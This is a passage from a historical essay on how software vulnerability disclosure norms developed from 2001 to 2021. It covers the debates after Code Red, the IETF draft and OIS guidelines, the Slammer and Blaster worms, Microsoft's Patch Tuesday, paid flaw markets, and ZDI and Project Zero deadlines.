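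Culp wanted finders to report a flaw to the vendor, work with it on a patch, and then publish which products were affected, what harm the flaw could do and how to guard against it, but not the exploit. *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), a hostile commentary in The Register, reported that large companies and security vendors welcomed Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

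Culp's claim about copied techniques was weakest for its main example, Code Red, the worm that had done the most damage. Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, had already disputed that example in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001). Code Red's author had adapted an earlier worm, which used an IIS flaw whose details nobody had published. Levy added that Code Red exploited eEye's flaw by a different and more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described. He accepted that announcing the flaw had triggered the worm, but thought Microsoft's bulletin was as likely to have done it as eEye's announcement. Because the earlier flaw had been kept secret, few makers of scanning and intrusion-detection tools had updated their products to look for it.

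Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. In a reply on 21 October, which the University of Fribourg archive quotes, Levy wrote that Culp had "entirely missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". In a message to Bugtraq, Levy conceded that detailed disclosure helped people who were careful about security and, in the short term, hurt those who did not keep up. He doubted that the careful would give up their advantage to protect the rest.

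The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the fullest reply in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier 2001). He described the danger from a flaw as a curve that rises when somebody discovers the flaw, rises again when the news spreads, and jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled attackers can use. A patch lowers the curve, but never to zero, because many people don't install it. The total harm is the area under the curve. Secrecy keeps the curve low but may let it run for years, while publication raises it in the hope that the vendor will fix the flaw sooner. Schneier thought experience favoured publication, because vendors had ignored flaws and threatened the people who found them before full disclosure. Like Levy, he thought that only working code made vendors take a problem seriously. He noted that Culp had asked researchers to keep quiet without promising that Microsoft would fix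 what they reported.

Schneier still agreed with much of the essay. He thought finders should give the vendor a few weeks' notice before publishing and then keep to the date, and he called it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He and Culp disagreed about demonstration code and, above all, about whether vendors would keep fixing flaws if they no longer feared publication. The later study by Arora and colleagues gives Schneier some support on that point, though it can't show how vendors would have behaved if Culp's view had prevailed.

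### The draft for the IETF

This much agreement made a common text look possible. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, the organisation behind the CVE list, and Chris Wysopal at @stake, the company that had absorbed the L0pht. On 15 February 2002 they submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards. They had consulted people from every side, including Culp, Marcus Ranum, Rain Forest Puppy, Russ Cooper of NTBugtraq and Shawn Hernan of CERT/CC.

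*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) defined "responsible" as following a formal, repeatable process, and divided the life of a flaw into seven phases, from its introduction into the product to follow-up after release. Vendors had to make reporting easy and accept reports from people who were not customers, and were supposed to have a team to handle reports and a standard email address to receive them. The finder was supposed to check that the flaw was real and that nobody had already reported it.

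*Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005), a student paper comparing six disclosure policies, describes the draft's timetable. The vendor would acknowledge a report within seven days, send an update every seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30 days. If the vendor did not respond, the finder would go to a coordinator. The vendor and the finder would agree on a publication date, and the vendor could then ask the finder to hold back details useful to attackers for up to 30 more days. Because this grace period came after the patch's release, it was the part of the draft that addressed the problem Code Red had exposed.

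The independent researcher Georgi Guninski thought the draft simply repeated Culp's essay, and in *Responsibility RFC* he was not surprised to find Culp among those who had sent comments. eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* reported that critics considered the definition of responsible disclosure too narrow, and that some thought vendors could use the wording to discourage disclosure altogether. According to IT World Canada, IETF members also complained that the authors had submitted the text without first asking for the IETF's views. "They didn't want input," said Jeffrey Schiller, an IETF area director.

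Christey and Wysopal soon withdrew the draft. Christey explained that summer, in *it's all about timing*, that the IETF's security advisory group did not want to take on a document about procedures when its business was network protocols. Neowin's *security bug disclosure standard dead in the water* quotes him as seeing no way to reach consensus on the issue, whatever the merits of the text. The IETF's record lists the draft as expired on 10 October 2002.

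The concern about scope had some merit, since rules about how people should treat one another fit oddly among specifications for network traffic. But the IETF was hard to replace. Christey wrote that other organisations supported the idea but were not set up, as the IETF was, to collect public comments or maintain a document. Later attempts took place in smaller groups.

The numbers in the draft were guesses, as CERT/CC's 45 days had been. On 1 August 2002, in the same discussion, Christey defended the 30 days but admitted there were no good statistics on how long vendors took to deal with a report.

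### The Full-Disclosure list and the Organization for Internet Safety

Some independent researchers preferred a forum to a standard. Guninski had already stopped posting to Bugtraq when he criticised the draft. In July 2002 a new mailing list called Full-Disclosure opened, and by the end of the month its subscribers were arguing about how long a finder should wait before publishing. That same month the security company Symantec agreed to buy SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq, so a large vendor was about to own the best-known open list.

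Symantec was also a founding member of the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS). At a Microsoft conference in November 2001, Culp had announced a coalition to put his ideas into practice, which the University of Fribourg archive identifies as the OIS. It was formally established in September 2002. Cencini and colleagues list Microsoft, Oracle, SGI, Symantec, @stake and Internet Security Systems (ISS) among the members, and note with surprise that nobody had invited researchers or end users. The OIS wanted the industry to regulate itself and opposed any federal law on disclosure.

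The Organization for Internet Safety published its first guidelines in July 2003 and a second version in September 2004. Under the second version, the finder sent the vendor a written summary, which the vendor had seven calendar days to acknowledge. If it didn't, the finder sent a reminder, waited three more days, and could then call in a coordinator or an arbitrator. The vendor had to update the finder every seven days. Nobody was to publish anything until a remedy existed, and the public would then get only a brief advisory. For the next 30 days, full exploit data would go only to people and organisations such as those defending systems, protecting critical infrastructure or enforcing the law.

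Independent researchers had several reasons to distrust this arrangement. Vendors and security companies had written the rules, but the finders had to wait to publish, and publication was often the only reward for those who worked alone. The 30-day rule also gave some people the details before others, and security companies could sell that early knowledge, as ISS already did. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, describes ISS's policy of telling paying subscribers about a flaw one day after telling the vendor, and asks what would stop an attacker from subscribing. Levy had raised the same objection in 2001 to a scheme linked to CERT/CC that offered members early warnings for $2,500 a year. He also expected any closed group of that size to leak, because smaller ones had.

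Legal threats from vendors hindered the search for a shared standard. In August 2002 Hewlett-Packard tried to use copyright and computer crime laws against a group that had disclosed flaws in its version of Unix. The January 2004 disclosure framework from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a council of advisers to the US president, recommended that vendors not threaten finders with legal action and that the government review the laws that made people afraid to report. It also asked finders never to release exploit code. The framework did not bind vendors or finders.

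By then there were enough written policies to compare. Cencini and colleagues include one that Cooper published for NTBugtraq in July 1999, eleven months before RFPolicy. Under the NTBugtraq policy, Cooper himself checked each report and passed it to the vendor.

| Policy | Date | Vendor's first reply due | Exploit details |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTBugtraq | July 1999 | 48 hours, excluding weekends | No limit |
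| RFPolicy, version 2 | October 2000 | 5 working days | No limit |
| IETF draft | February 2002 | 7 days | Vendor may ask for up to 30 days' delay |
| NIAC framework | January 2004 | 7 business days | Finder should not publish |
| OIS guidelines, version 2 | September 2004 | 7 calendar days | Restricted to defenders and similar bodies for 30 days |

The policies came from a hacker, a list moderator, an industry group and a government council, but their early steps are very similar. Under all of them, the vendor gets a report from the finder or through a go-between such as Cooper, and should answer it within about a week. The policies differ on exploits, as Culp and his critics did in 2001.

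### ISO/IEC 29147

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, published the formal standard as a pair of documents. ISO/IEC 30111, from November 2013, covers how a vendor checks a report internally, finds the cause and prepares a remedy. ISO/IEC 29147, from February 2014, covers the vendor's dealings with finders and users. Both are guidance for vendors, and neither sets a date after which a finder may publish.

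National standards bodies vote on ISO texts and nominate most of the experts who draft them. A company that sells software in many countries can afford to send someone to years of meetings. An independent researcher usually can't, and people who only use the software are even less likely to take part.

ISO/IEC 29147 was published about 12 years and 7 months after Code Red's main outbreak on 19 July 2001. Christey and Wysopal's draft appeared only seven months after the outbreak. The rest of the delay came from finding a body that would adopt the text and that enough of the parties would accept.

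General adoption came much sooner than the formal standard, though it is harder to date. Neowin reported in 2002 that many researchers and vendors followed the practices in the draft. In April 2003 Shepherd still found no formal, accepted and enforced standard, and that June Fisher (2003), in *When to Shed Light*, reported that people were publishing flaws before patches existed and even stealing unpublished bulletins from researchers' computers. In December 2005 Cencini and colleagues described responsible disclosure as the middle road that most researchers, users and vendors seemed to prefer, but added that nobody had yet found a version everyone would adopt. They were three students giving their judgement, not reporting a survey. If their judgement is roughly right, general adoption came about four and a half years after Code Red, and the formal standard took eight years longer.

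Vendors also changed their procedures without waiting for ISO. Microsoft reorganised its patching in 2003 and 2004 and published its policy on coordinated disclosure in 2010. When ISO/IEC 29147 appeared, vendors new to the subject could use it to set up a process that experienced companies had been running for years. Whoever found a flaw still decided the length of the disclosure window.

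## Slammer, Blaster and the monthly patch, 2003 to 2004

Microsoft moved its security patches to a monthly schedule in October 2003 and turned on the Windows firewall by default in August 2004, about ten years before ISO/IEC 29147 came out. Both changes followed worms that exploited flaws Microsoft had already patched. A different disclosure window would have done little for the victims, who needed patches they could install in time or protection that worked without a patch.

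### Ten minutes

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began to spread among computers running Microsoft's database program, SQL Server 2000, or its smaller version, MSDE. An over-long message to the program could overwrite part of its memory and run the sender's code. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true number was higher because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept some infected machines from ever probing the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

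Slammer did its damage through the traffic it created, as it carried no destructive code. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, could not use the terminals where they entered calls.

Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, sent by a method that needs no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its Internet connection allowed. Code Red, the web-server worm of 2001, was slower because it had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer or a timeout. Early in the Slammer outbreak, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second, and the fastest one the researchers saw sent 26,000.

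Those figures are enough for a rough estimate of the worm's growth rate. The Internet had about 4.3 billion addresses, and about 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, so a random probe would hit one about once in 57,000 tries. A machine sending 4,000 probes a second would therefore find a victim about every 14 seconds. Each victim then started probing too. Under continuous growth of this kind, the number of infected machines doubles in 0.69 times that interval (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), or about ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a companion report by the same team, gave a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one. The difference would disappear if there were somewhat more vulnerable machines than the researchers could count.

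At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine becomes about 130 in a minute. Reaching 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings.

- At Slammer's rate, 16.2 doublings take 138 seconds.
- At Code Red's rate of one doubling every 37 minutes, they take ten hours.

Slammer needed longer than 138 seconds in practice. After about three minutes its own traffic had filled many of the lines it depended on, and more and more of its probes reached machines that were already infected. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered a quick response. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because few other programs needed the channel it used. The blocking relieved the network but protected almost no machines, since nearly every vulnerable one was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not react to such a worm at all and that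 defences would have to be automatic.

The only useful human action was one that owners could have taken months earlier. Microsoft had released the patch in July 2002.

### The code inside the worm

David Litchfield, a co-founder of the British company Next Generation Security Software, had discovered the flaw. According to his 2010 account, *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, he was testing a Frankfurt bank's database servers on 22 May 2002 when he sent SQL Server single bytes to see how it responded, and one of them crashed it. He found several flaws, wrote an exploit for the most serious and sent it to Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to let him speak about the flaws at the Black Hat conference that summer because the patch would be ready. There he showed the exploit and warned that the next big worm could use the flaw.

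Litchfield had done nearly everything that supporters of coordinated disclosure asked of someone who finds a vulnerability. The one disputed step was publishing the exploit, which Slammer's author used.

Four days after the outbreak, the Washington Post quoted Litchfield as saying "I will probably no longer publish such code", in a passage that Smith (2003) copied to Bugtraq. Litchfield replied on the list the same day, confirming that the worm used the same memory addresses as his code and the same filler instructions in the same place. He thought the worm's author had been capable of writing the rest alone and had saved perhaps twenty minutes by using his code. Moore and colleagues, who also analyzed the worm, put more emphasis on the borrowing. They wrote that much of the code came from a published exploit, and rated the author's skill as decent but unremarkable.

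Litchfield worried less about the twenty minutes than about a future worm that could disable an emergency service and kill someone. He did not want to have contributed to that. He was due to present another Microsoft flaw in February and had not decided whether to publish the code or even discuss the flaw in public.

Litchfield's doubts about publishing exploit code lasted about a week. Coombs (2003), in *Response to David Litchfield on Responsible Disclosure and Infosec Research*, urged him to continue because the public gains little or no security from obscurity. By 30 January more than 100 people had replied, all wanting him to continue, according to Fisher's *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions* (2003). At that point Litchfield was inclined to decide case by case and to publish code only after a grace period. On 5 February, eleven days after the worm, he announced that he and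 his brother would carry on as before. Fisher's *NGS Researchers to Continue Sharing Code* (2003) reports his reasons, which were that attackers were already writing and sharing exploits, defenders had to learn from the same material, and executives often believed in a danger only when an administrator demonstrated it.

Readers of Bugtraq, a list for publishing such details, persuaded him, and nobody had asked the owners of the infected servers. His argument about executives is also hard to reconcile with his own later estimate. Based on his firm's test break-ins, he guessed that nine in ten SQL Servers had lacked the patch before Slammer and one in ten afterwards. If that is anywhere near right, the public exploit had led few owners to patch in almost six months, while the worm led most of them to do so almost immediately.

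Slammer therefore did not change the norm on demonstration exploits. Introducing Litchfield's 2010 article, the editor credited the worm with changing how many researchers handled exploit code, but Litchfield described only his own second thoughts. The next big Windows flaw, in July 2003, is a better test of whether the norm had changed. Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003) reported that at least three groups published exploit code for the flaw within a week of the patch.

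### Blaster, Witty and Sasser

That flaw was in a Windows service that lets a program on one computer run code on another, and the service was on by default. Microsoft (2003) released the patch and its bulletin on 16 July, but left out the details that would have helped an attacker. One researcher recalled on the blog Errata Security (2013) that his team worked out everything Microsoft had left out within an hour, and that one of them had a rough working exploit about three hours later. He was writing ten years after the event, but the exploits published that week make his account easy to believe.

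On 26 July another researcher posted a working exploit to the Full-Disclosure mailing list. The Blaster worm, which appeared on 11 August, contained code copied from that exploit and infected at least 100,000 machines. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes, far more slowly than with Slammer but still too fast for an office that had to find and patch its computers one by one. Blaster also programmed infected machines to start flooding Microsoft's Windows Update site on the Saturday after its release, which could have stopped victims from downloading the patch there.

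A grace period of the kind Litchfield briefly favoured would have helped a little against Blaster. The 30-day delay in the withdrawn IETF draft would have kept the copied exploit off the list until 15 August, four days after the worm struck. Blaster's author would have had to wait or write an exploit, as the skilled team had done. The same rule would have made no difference to Slammer, because its author had nearly six months.

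Witty, which attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS), left even less time to patch. ISS was one of the companies behind the disclosure guidelines of the Organization for Internet Safety. eEye, which had also reported Code Red's flaw, found this one on 8 March 2004. The two companies announced it together on 18 March, with a fix, and the worm began spreading the next evening. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that it infected at most 12,000 machines, almost all of the vulnerable ones, in about 45 minutes. Each copy repeatedly sent out 20,000 packets and then overwrote a random part of the hard disk, until the machine crashed.

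Witty infected its victims through the firewall they had bought to protect themselves. Shannon and Moore concluded that the patch model had "failed spectacularly". It required ordinary users to watch for announcements and install each patch at once, often by complicated steps in a fixed order, and this time even careful users had only a day. The conclusion is reasonable, but one day may exaggerate how fast an outsider could turn an announcement into a worm. Witty infected 110 machines within ten seconds, which is practically impossible by random probing from a single machine. Its author must have had a list of targets or machines already under control, and may have started work before 18 March.

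Sasser, the last of the four, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 13 April 2004. Seltzer (2004) reported in *Exploit Circulating for Windows LSASS Vulnerability* that an existing worm was already using the flaw by 29 April. Microsoft's first notice about Sasser, *What You Should Know About the Sasser Worm* (2004), is dated 1 May. Three days later there were four variants, and Bekker (2004) reported in *Four Versions of Sasser Worm Spreading Chaos* that infected Windows 2000 and XP machines generally crashed.

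| Worm | Software attacked | Patch released | Worm appeared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | SQL Server 2000 and MSDE | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 178 to 208 |
| Blaster | Windows | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| Witty | ISS firewalls | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | 1 |
| Sasser | Windows | 13 April 2004 | By 1 May 2004 | At most 18 |
| Zotob | Windows | August 2005 | 14 August 2005 | Under 5 |

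The last row, from *The Zotob Storm* (Schneier, 2005), shows a shorter interval than Sasser's. The intervals after Slammer are all short, but five worms are too few to establish a trend. They are still useful for judging whether a company patches quickly enough. A company that took two weeks to test and install each patch would have escaped Slammer, Blaster and probably Sasser, but not Witty or Zotob.

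### What Microsoft had already begun

A year before Slammer, Bill Gates made security Microsoft's highest priority in an email to all staff that launched an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Windows Patch Tuesday* (2023) dates the email 12 January 2002, while Neowin's *Microsoft looks back at 20 years of its Patch Tuesday* gives 15 January. The later date fits Litchfield's remark that Slammer came one year and ten days after the email.

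| Step | Date | After Slammer | After Blaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Computing memo | 15 January 2002 | 375 days before | 573 days before |
| Monthly patches announced | 9 October 2003 | 257 days | 59 days |
| First monthly release | 15 October 2003 | 263 days | 65 days |
| Security Development Lifecycle becomes compulsory | 2004 | 1 to 2 years | Up to 16 months |
| Windows XP Service Pack 2 | August 2004 | About 18 months | About 12 months |

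The change that a worm most clearly caused, Microsoft's plan for responding to security incidents, was also the least visible to customers. Wilson, a Microsoft manager, writes in *Sasser worm anniversary MSRC learnings* (2005) that the review after Slammer prompted the company to write the plan. When Blaster arrived six months later, staff were still putting it into practice, and recovery took 38 days. After company-wide drills, recovery from Sasser took five days. Wilson does not define recovery, and the two worms differed, so the drills may not explain all of the improvement. Two years after the Blaster outbreak, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of the worm a day, as eWeek reported in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

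Microsoft first released each patch when it was ready, then moved to weekly bulletins on Wednesdays, and then to a monthly schedule, as described in its *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023). Customers had been asking for a change of this kind. The timing of patches had been their most common request, according to Microsoft's *10 years of Update Tuesdays* (2013).

Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the monthly schedule at a conference in New Orleans on 9 October 2003. According to Naraine (2003), in *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*, he explained that customers felt they had to drop everything for each patch and could not keep up, and that the time between a patch and an attack was shrinking. Ballmer also admitted that having 68 patching systems was "a little extreme". Redmond Magazine's *Security Tops Priorities at Microsoft Partner Conference* (2003) suggested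 that the main reason for the change was probably the complaints and constant bad press.

Later company accounts put the change in September or on 1 October, but Microsoft's press release (2003) dates from the day of the speech. In it, Microsoft also promised engineering work that included two patch installers for recent versions of Windows in place of many, a way to undo any new patch, 30 per cent fewer restarts, and a reworked Windows XP. Most of this was due in the first half of 2004. Microsoft could hardly have planned all of it in the 59 days since Blaster. More likely, the worms made existing plans a priority and gave Ballmer a reason to present them together as the answer to a crisis.

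Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP, was also in preparation before October. The bulletin for Blaster's flaw, which Microsoft last revised on 10 September, lists it as one of the updates that would include the fix. Windows XP already had a firewall, a program that blocks unrequested traffic from the network, but owners had to turn it on. According to the same bulletin, it would stop an attack over the Internet if they did. By the time of Ballmer's speech, Microsoft had announced that it would turn the firewall on by default, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Ballmer Speech Short on New Approaches* (2003) noted. Blaster is a likely reason, because it showed how many people had left an effective defence unused. Microsoft's documentation for Service Pack 2 presents the default firewall as protection against network attacks like Blaster.

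Service Pack 2 came out in August 2004, at least a month after the date Ballmer had given and too late for Sasser. Microsoft (2004) told customers that a firewall would generally have blocked that worm. A year after the release, the company reported few Blaster or Sasser infections on machines with the update and credited its work on hardening Windows, including the firewall. But Service Pack 2 also contained the patch for Blaster's flaw, so infection counts alone could not separate the firewall's effect from the patch's.

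The Security Development Lifecycle came more directly from the Gates memo. It was a set of compulsory procedures meant to leave fewer flaws to patch. Designers had to work out how an attacker might abuse a new feature, programmers had to run tools that search code for common mistakes, and security staff reviewed each product before its release. Slammer seems to have sped up this work for at least one product. Litchfield had heard that Microsoft stopped work on the next version of SQL Server while the whole team searched the existing code for flaws, and then searched the unfinished version too. That version went more than three years after its release before anyone found a major flaw in it. Litchfield still believed Microsoft would have reached the same place without "the wee nudge from Slammer".

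### Why one company could move in months

Ballmer announced the monthly schedule on a Thursday, and the first release came out the following Wednesday. He needed no vote or outside approval. Christey and Wysopal had needed the agreement of vendors, finders and a standards body that doubted disclosure was its business. CERT/CC could set a date for its own publications but could not make anybody write a patch. Microsoft wrote the patches, owned the channel that delivered them and chose Windows' default settings.

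The schedule also required little of Microsoft. CERT/CC's 45-day rule had put pressure on vendors, whereas the monthly schedule gave customers something they wanted and made Microsoft's own work more regular. That is probably why the calendar changed within two months of Blaster, while the engineering took most of a year.

A company can change a default setting in a new product with a single decision, but the change reaches existing machines only as their owners update them. Ballmer pointed out that even if Microsoft fixed every flaw overnight, 600 million computers would still be in use, many of them running old versions. Microsoft estimated in May 2004 that tens of millions of customers had turned on automatic updates and should already have been safe from Sasser, a small part of that 600 million. Service Pack 2 did nothing for Windows 2000, which Sasser also attacked, or for the firewalls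 that Witty entered.

### The price of waiting for Tuesday

After that first Wednesday, Microsoft released its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which users came to call Patch Tuesday. Administrators could plan for the day, test several patches together and restart each machine once. But Microsoft might hold a finished patch for weeks. Information Age's *Ballmer makes new security and patching pledges* explained that customers would get a patch with the next monthly release unless the flaw needed an immediate fix.

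Second Tuesdays fall 28 or 35 days apart. If patches are finished at random times, they wait an average of about 15 days for release, compared with three and a half days on a weekly schedule. The first monthly release came after a five-week gap in the regular Wednesday series and contained seven bulletins, five of them critical. Bekker (2003), in *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin*, concluded that the company had apparently been saving them up. During that gap, Microsoft used the exception for emergencies once, to issue an urgent patch for Internet Explorer on 3 October.

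Whether those extra days were dangerous depends on who else knew about the flaws. Ballmer maintained that very few attacks came before a patch and that attackers studied the patches to learn how to exploit the flaws. If he was right, a flaw became dangerous mainly on the day Microsoft released the fix, so it made sense to pick a day when administrators were ready. Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all fit this account, since each came after the patch. But worms are easy to notice, and Microsoft's evidence, like CERT/CC's in the 1990s, would seldom have included intruders who avoided detection. If an intruder already knew about a flaw, the monthly schedule added about twelve days to the victims' exposure.

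Combining patches also had a drawback. The update that closed Sasser's flaw closed 13 others, so an administrator who held it back because it broke one program left all 14 open. A fixed date also did not make owners install patches promptly. Six months into the new schedule, Sasser still found many machines without an 18-day-old patch. Microsoft was still releasing patches monthly in October 2026, when a single release covered more than 1,400 flaws (Muncaster, 2026, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*). That November, WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reported that fewer than half of the company computers in a sample had installed one recent release two weeks after it came out.

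The monthly schedule also affected people who reported flaws to Microsoft. Those who had agreed to wait for a patch now had to wait for the scheduled Tuesday too, and a fix that missed one release by a day would not come out for at least another four weeks. Microsoft had set the schedule without consulting them, and they were not obliged to follow it.

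## Publication deadlines set by researchers, 2002 to 2025

Researchers did not control Microsoft's patch schedule, but they still decided whom to tell about a flaw and when to publish it. From 2002 some sold their findings to buyers, who then decided when to publish them. In 2010 the largest buyer set a deadline for every vendor it dealt with, and in 2014 Google formed a team whose 90-day rule became better known than any disclosure rule written by a committee.

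### Paying for flaws

iDefense, a company that sold security warnings, wrote to researchers on 7 August 2002 offering to buy advance notice of vulnerabilities. It pointed out that similar services charged clients for such information and paid the finders nothing. iDefense would credit the finder and pay up to $400 a report, according to Delio (2002).

iDefense had no competitor in buying flaws until July 2005, when TippingPoint, a division of the network company 3Com, opened the Zero Day Initiative, or ZDI. (A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet.) ZDI bought exclusive rights to a finding, reported the flaw to the vendor, and meanwhile gave TippingPoint's customers a filter that blocked attacks on it. Within days iDefense doubled its prices. Naraine (2005) reported in *Price War* that exploit code for a serious flaw in Internet Explorer could already sell for more than $6,000. Microsoft's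 head of security response said the company was happy for others to buy flaws and pass them on, but did not think it should pay for them itself.

A finder who sold a flaw gave up the right to publish it, so the buyer's policy on when to publish applied to every flaw it bought. For its first five years ZDI waited for the vendor, however long that took.

In March 2009, three well-known researchers, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov, announced at the CanSecWest security conference that vendors would get "no more free bugs" from them in most cases. They argued that bug reports now had a market price. At the conference's hacking contest, a competitor had won $5,000 for breaking into Internet Explorer 8 with a flaw that Miller thought would sell for at least $50,000 elsewhere. Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* also quotes Dai Zovi on the legal risk to researchers,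 who could face a lawsuit or even jail for volunteering a flaw, while vendors promised nothing in return.

The protest included no proposal on timing, but it showed vendors that finders could take their reports elsewhere. Some buyers never told the vendor about the flaws they bought. According to Gorenc's *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative* (2020), Google and Microsoft both started paying for reports between 2010 and 2015.

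### The summer of 2010

In 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Attackers then used it against more than 10,000 machines, by Microsoft's count (eWeek, *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues*).

On 20 July 2010 Ormandy and six colleagues set out Google's position in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse et al., 2010). They complained that vendors were using the word "responsible" to put off repairs, sometimes for years, while attackers with the same tools found the same flaws. They suggested that vendors take at most 60 days to fix a critical flaw in widely used software. Google would support researchers who set such a deadline and published an analysis when a vendor missed it, but did not oblige them to. In September the team added that after 60 days they thought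 users were better off knowing enough to switch off a faulty feature than waiting for a patch, and that the deadline was not meant to punish anyone.

Microsoft responded the same month by replacing "responsible" with "coordinated" in the name of its disclosure policy. Katie Moussouris explained in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that people could not agree on what was responsible. Chris Wysopal, co-author of the abandoned 2002 draft, had suggested the same change, and the draft that became ISO/IEC 29147 had already dropped the word from its title. The policy itself changed only a little. Once attacks were under way, the finder and the vendor could publish advice before a patch was ready. Microsoft still refused to set a deadline, because an update that failed in even 1 per cent of tests could affect millions of customers. Its formal statement, *Announcing Coordinated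 Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), added that ten years' experience had shown that attacks became much more likely once details were public.

ZDI acted next. From 4 August, it gave vendors six months to patch a flaw before publishing a limited advisory with advice on protection. It held about 90 flaws that vendors had left unpatched for more than six months, 31 of them for more than a year. In Threatpost's *Vulnerability Broker Draws Line in Disclosure Sand*, Aaron Portnoy, who managed the research team, said that tracking the old cases was taking time from the new ones, which were arriving twice as fast. ZDI also kept receiving the same flaw from different people, so Portnoy concluded that others must know about the flaws still waiting for a patch.

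The six-month deadline has had the best independent test of these deadlines. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared 56 flaws that ZDI reported to vendors over 87 days from November 2009 with 81 that it reported in the 87 days after announcing the deadline.

| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
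| Median time to patch or publication | 190 days | 118 days |
| Took more than six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Published without a patch | 1 | 12 |

Vendors worked faster, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. The flaws that ZDI published unpatched at the deadline do not distort the median, because they all fall in the slower half. But users also learned of a dozen flaws they could not yet patch, compared with one before. The study supports Google's figure less strongly. Of 473 flaws that ZDI made public between November 2009 and April 2011, only 17 per cent had taken less than 60 days.

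In its first year under the new rule, ZDI published 29 flaws that had no patch, including some in products from Cisco, HP, IBM and Microsoft. HD Moore of the security company Rapid7, which had its own deadline, said in Dark Reading's *Zero Day Initiative* that "the world didn't end". By February 2015, ZDI had shortened its deadline to 120 days.

### Project Zero's ninety days

On 15 July 2014, Google announced Project Zero, a team of full-time researchers who would look for flaws in any widely used software, whoever made it. In the launch post, Evans (2014) promised only to work with vendors on fixes "in a reasonable time". The notice attached to each report set a 90-day deadline, after which Project Zero would publish the details whether or not a patch existed. Since 2013, Google had asked vendors to act within seven days on flaws that attackers were already using.

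Google chose 90 days as a compromise between CERT/CC's 45 days and ZDI's 120, after more than a decade of letting vendors set the date. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls in its FAQ, which it has kept up to date, that many fixes had taken over six months and some never came.

In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows 8.1 days before Microsoft's patch was due. Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy* reported that Google had refused to wait two more days. In February Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that named a release date within that time, and moved deadlines that fell on weekends and US holidays to the next working day.

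The extra 14 days made the most difference to companies with monthly releases. A 90-day deadline falls on average about 15 days after Microsoft's last Patch Tuesday, so the company had about 75 days to prepare a fix before the change and about 89 after it.

Google (2015) published its first figures with the change. Vendors had fixed 85 per cent of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95 per cent of the 73 that had been both reported by Project Zero and fixed since 1 October 2014. The second figure overstates vendors' speed because only 135 days had passed since that date, so the group excluded any flaw that took longer to fix.

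**The full 90 days, January 2020.** Until the end of 2019, a Project Zero researcher could publish a flaw as soon as a patch came out. Vendors complained that this left users no time to install the patch, and that they could not predict when a researcher would consider a flaw fixed. Project Zero was concerned that too many patches blocked only the attack it had reported and left the underlying fault in place, and that pressure for speed might be making this worse. Willis (2020), who announced the new rule, reported that vendors now fixed 97.7 per cent of flaws within the deadline. From 1 January, Project Zero would wait the full 90 days even if the patch came on day 20, so a vendor that worked quickly would give its users more time to update.

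**90+30 policy, April 2021.** Vendors did not patch noticeably sooner during the 2020 trial, and they still worried about details appearing before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and, if they met that deadline, held back the technical details for another 30 days so that users had time to update (Willis, 2021).

| Vendor releases the patch | Details published under the 2019 rule | Under the 2020 rule | Under the 2021 rule |
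|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | From day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Day 60 | From day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Day 85 | From day 85 | Day 90 | Day 115 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Some time after day 100 | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| No patch expected by day 104 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

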